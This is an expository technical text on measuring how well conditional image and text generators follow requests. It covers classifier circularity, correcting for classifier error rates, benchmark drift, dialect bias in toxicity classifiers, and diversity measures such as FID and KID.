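Kelly and colleagues built a joint energy-based model, a single network that both generates images and classifies their attributes. They generated 100 images for each requested pair of attributes, and the network's own classifier labeled more than 97% of them as having the requested attributes. Kelly and colleagues rightly call this a check of internal consistency. It shows that the generator and the classifier agree, but both could be wrong about what a beard looks like. They relied mainly on looking at the images, and noted that a separately trained classifier would have been a slightly better test.

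They also sometimes generated ten times as many images as they needed and kept those that their own classifier scored highest. After this selection, the same classifier can no longer measure adherence. Suppose 10% of a generator's images show glasses, and a classifier accepts 90% of the images with glasses and 5% of those without. It then keeps 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% of all images, and a third of the kept images have no glasses. The same classifier would score the kept images at 100%, although their true adherence is 67%. Another classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would accept about 62% of them.

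Steering a sample with a classifier, or training on the classifier's labels, has a similar but weaker effect. Korbak and colleagues, for instance, reported toxicity scores from the same classifier that had tagged their training text. Evaluating with a different classifier helps only partly, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

The problem also affects methods that check an image repeatedly while producing it. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a program that turns a prompt into a list of requirements, such as three red cups to the left of four blue bowls, then edits or regenerates the image until the image passes every check or the program has made 32 attempts. This raised the score on GenEval 2, a benchmark that also checks images against a list of requirements, from 34.16% to 71.46%. Much of the gain is probably real, because the program relies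 mostly on object detectors and similar tools, while the benchmark uses a model that answers questions about the image. But because the program searches for images that pass, it will also find some that both evaluators wrongly accept.

Human ratings can show how much of such a gain is real. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) used VQAScore, a model's estimate of the probability that an image shows what the prompt describes, to choose the best of three to nine images. Choosing by VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as choosing by other automatic scores.

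An easier precaution is to add a judge from another family of models. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports separate scores from Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B on one benchmark. It also uses the InternVL model to answer four yes-or-no questions about each image, which test for leakage of visual styles that nobody requested. A score based only on the prompt's requirements would miss this leakage.

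### Correcting for a fallible evaluator

Even an independent classifier makes mistakes, but a researcher who knows how often it makes them can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of samples with the attribute that the classifier accepts. Specificity is the share of samples without the attribute that it rejects. The accepted samples include correct acceptances and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

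Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 and accepts 83% of the samples, the true rate is 0.63/0.7 = 90%. The observed rate is too low here because the classifier wrongly rejects more samples than it wrongly accepts.

The correction also magnifies random error. With 100 samples, the 83% has a margin of error of about 7.4 points, and dividing by 0.7 increases this to about 10.5 points for the corrected rate. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, the classifier does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

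More seriously, researchers usually measure the two error rates on real samples, but the formula works only if the rates are the same for generated ones, and they probably differ. A real photo of someone without glasses shows bare eyes, but a failed attempt to generate glasses may show a smudge or half a frame. If the classifier rejects only 30% of such failures instead of 80%, the same observed 83% means a true rate of 65%. Strong guidance, however, produces very typical examples, which are easier to recognise than ordinary photos, so the sensitivity may be higher than on real samples.

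Researchers can have people label a random selection of the generated samples, then calculate the error rates from the labels. They have to repeat this for each generator they compare, since different generators fail in different ways.

### Twelve text generators on the same prompts

Published adherence figures are hard to compare because papers tend to use different prompts and classifiers. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts. They averaged the results of three existing classifiers to score sentiment, and of three others to score topic.

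They could compare six systems with the figures in the original papers. PPLM and DExperts, described earlier, steer the choice of tokens, and CAT-PAW and BOLT also adjust token probabilities. Prior CTG and DisCup put learned vectors in front of the text. The table gives the percentage of texts the classifiers accepted.

| System and attribute | Original paper | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
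| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few systems.

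The fall for DExperts needs a different explanation from the others. Each text had to be either positive or negative, so a system that did not use the requested sentiment would score about 50%. Over all the prompts, DExperts scored 50.5%, 50.3% and 50.4% with the three classifiers, so the choice of classifier can't explain the result. Multi CTG also scored at chance level, with 50.1% for two sentiments, 24.9% for four topics and 12.5% for both together. Both systems apparently did not receive or did not use the requested values. An error in running the code could cause this as easily as an inflated claim in the original paper, and Lorandi and Belz do not establish which it was.

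The choice of classifier did matter for GeDi, which steers text with a small tagged model. GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% with two sentiment classifiers, based on the language models DistilBERT and T5, and ranked above Prior CTG with both. With the third, based on DeBERTa, it scored 81.0% and ranked well below Prior CTG. The DeBERTa classifier came from the work that introduced Prior CTG, which might explain the difference. But PPLM ranked above Prior CTG on topics with the DeBERTa classifier from the same work, so the evidence of bias towards Prior CTG is weak.

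These results also show how the correction formula can fail. Lorandi and Belz tested the sentiment classifiers on real Yelp reviews, where their accuracies were 90.5% for DistilBERT, 95.2% for T5 and 85.7% for DeBERTa. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so the average of sensitivity and specificity is the accuracy, and the formula becomes

true rate = (observed rate + accuracy − 1) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

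For GeDi, this gives 106% with DistilBERT, 103% with T5 and 93% with DeBERTa. The true rate can't exceed 100%, and with thousands of texts, chance can't explain the two estimates that do. So at least two of the classifiers must have made fewer mistakes on GeDi's text than on the reviews, perhaps because GeDi's text expresses its sentiment more plainly.

The results also depend on how success is defined. When users request both a sentiment and a topic, papers typically average the two success rates. Prior CTG's average was 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both attributes. Similarly, with four keywords requested, 99.0% of BOLT's texts contained at least one and 26.7% contained all four.

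The 12 systems are old, and even the general-purpose chatbots among them, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, date from 2023. The finding that specialised systems outperformed those chatbots is therefore weak evidence about current models. The lesson about measurement is less dated, but the study used no human raters, so an error common to all three classifiers would go unnoticed.

### Image benchmarks that drift from human judgement

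A classifier that was reliable when a benchmark appeared can become unreliable as generators improve. GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. It relies on an object detector that has not changed since. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight popular models. GenEval's scores agreed well with human judgements when it was released, but for recent models they differed by as much as 17.7 percentage points. That gap is much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often cite as progress.

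The drift also hid that the best generators had nearly solved the benchmark. A fixed detector keeps the same weaknesses, so once a generator makes few mistakes, most of the remaining failures may be detector errors. Researchers could then end up working on producing images that the detector scores well.

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with varying numbers of requirements. In its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, a vision-language model answers a question about each requirement, and the method records the probability of the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of requirements that an image meets. The geometric mean is a stricter score for the whole prompt. For example, if four requirements have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.79 and the geometric mean is 0.25. Mun and colleagues found a similar gap for the image generator FLUX.2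 Klein, which scored 79.06% with the arithmetic mean and 34.16% with the geometric mean before any repeated checking.

Kamath and colleagues report that Soft-TIFA agrees with people better than VQAScore and similar methods, which make one overall judgement of each image. They argue that Soft-TIFA should also drift less from human judgement over time, because it uses simple questions about single requirements. This is plausible, since counting cups is easier than judging a whole scene, but only future comparisons with human ratings can confirm it, and Kamath and colleagues recommend continual audits.

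Automatic scores can also disagree about the same images. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on criticism of its own images. Its geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 fell from 32.58 to 32.37, while the share of requirements that a Gemini model judged to be met rose from 81.69% to 82.24%. The HumanPref score, which comes from a model despite its name, also rose, from 6.65 to 6.91 out of 10.

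Changes of a few tenths of a point may be only noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that, with one image per prompt, random variation gives the geometric-mean score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for one image model and 2.4 for another. Using four images per prompt halves both figures.

A benchmark validated on human ratings may still agree with them only weakly. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can check objects outside a fixed list. A language model breaks the prompt down, a detector finds the objects, and further models check their attributes. Four people rated 500 images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. The benchmark's scores correlated at 0.222 with the rounded average ratings, compared with −0.030 for GenEval.

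This is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.222 means the scores account for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. With unrounded averages, the correlation fell to 0.104, or about 1% of the variation. The raters agreed closely, so inconsistent ratings do not explain the weak result. Pramanik and colleagues also checked 24,012 detected objects by hand and found 96.58% of them correct. That audit did not count objects the detector missed, which lower an image's score just as absent objects do.

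### When a classifier treats dialect as toxicity

A classifier's errors are especially harmful when they mainly affect particular groups. Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. Words such as "gay" occur unusually often in the offensive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Many classifiers also give higher toxicity scores to African-American English.

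Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, showed that these errors carry over to language models. Several methods for reducing toxicity made the models worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minorities. The researchers traced this decline to such accidental correlations in the labelled data.

Later that year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, confirmed the problem and examined how it distorts evaluation. They reduced toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering it with PPLM. They then used Perspective API, a popular classifier for online comments, to count how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. For harmless prompts, the best combinations of methods lowered this rate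 from 44% to 1%.

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were harmless. Among the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

When real cases are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts the classifier flags, as with the automatic labeller discussed earlier. Further reductions in the score then come mostly from removing harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags.

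Welbl and colleagues' filtering of the training data shows the effect on variety. They used Perspective for this filtering as well as for evaluation, so part of their evaluation was circular, although they filtered the output with a separate classifier. The strictest threshold kept only 22% of the documents. Filtering made the model worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, but predictions worsened more for sentences about female actors than about male ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

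The classifier was also misleading about the filtered model's responses to different dialects. Perspective found at least one toxic continuation for 22% of prompts that were tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large. They rated only 100 texts per group, which is too few to rule out a small difference.

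The model learned p(x | the classifier accepts x), and the classifier partly selected for text that does not mention gay people. The model could satisfy that condition perfectly without providing what the user meant by non-toxic text.

Correcting a classifier after training on biased labels has had limited success. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested existing methods for removing such biases and found that relabelling the data worked better. Their relabelling took dialect into account and weakened the classifier's association between African-American English and toxicity. All these experiments used models and classifiers from 2021, so the effect sizes may differ today, but the mechanism applies to any classifier whose labels have the same flaw.

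### Measuring variety as well as adherence

An accurate attribute classifier still measures only adherence. A test of distributional fidelity has to compare the generated samples for a condition with real samples that meet it. For images, the most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the real and generated images' features:

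FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The auxiliary classifier GAN in the earlier example produced a mean of 1.17 instead of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.80 instead of 1, so its FID for that class would be 0.17² + 0.20² ≈ 0.07. Its FID for both classes together would be zero, so researchers should calculate FID separately for each condition.

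FID compares only means and covariances. If half the real samples have the value −1 and half have +1, a generator that produces N(0,1) gets a perfect score of zero. The kernel inception distance (KID) normally compares moments up to the third order, including skewness, but it also gives zero in this example. Pramanik and colleagues say that FID can miss wrong counts, swapped attributes and misplaced objects.

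Both measures need real samples that meet the condition, which is a problem for rare attributes. FID uses the full covariance matrix of the 2,048 features that the usual network produces, and CelebA's training set has only 1,387 blond men, too few to estimate that matrix well. FID also tends to be too high when there are few samples. KID does not have this bias, so it is better for small groups, although its estimates can still vary a lot.

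Recall is the share of real images whose features fall inside at least one of the spheres drawn around the generated images' features. Each sphere extends to one of that image's nearest generated neighbours. Recall falls when a group is missing from the generated images, but it barely changes when the proportions are wrong, since the spheres around a few generated images of men may cover most real images of men. A strange generated image far from the others can also raise recall, because its sphere is very large.

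For the invented photo collection, where 10% of blond people are men, the table shows which faults each of these measures would reveal with plenty of samples and an accurate classifier.

| Fault when the user requests "blond" | Adherence | Share of men | Recall | FID for "blond" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Produces only blond women | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
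| Produces 1% men instead of 10% | No | Yes | Barely | Slightly |
| Repeats one man and nine women | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The share of men is the easiest of these figures to interpret, but a figure like this can only show faults in features someone chose to count. It also requires a second classifier, which has its own errors.

Measures of text variety are often cruder. Lorandi and Belz report the share of distinct words and short phrases in each system's output. DExperts had the highest share of distinct words, although the requested sentiment had no effect on its output. The measure does not compare the output with real text, so random words would score even higher.

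One can also measure how well the model predicts real text that meets the condition, using its average loss per token. But Welbl and colleagues prove that this loss can barely rise even when a filter removes nearly all text on a subject. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. Suppose a filter accepts 1% of texts about women and 100% of other texts. The loss on a 100-token text about a woman then rises by at most 0.046 per token, about 2% of the unfiltered model's average loss of 2.40, even though texts about women have become a hundred times rarer relative to other texts.
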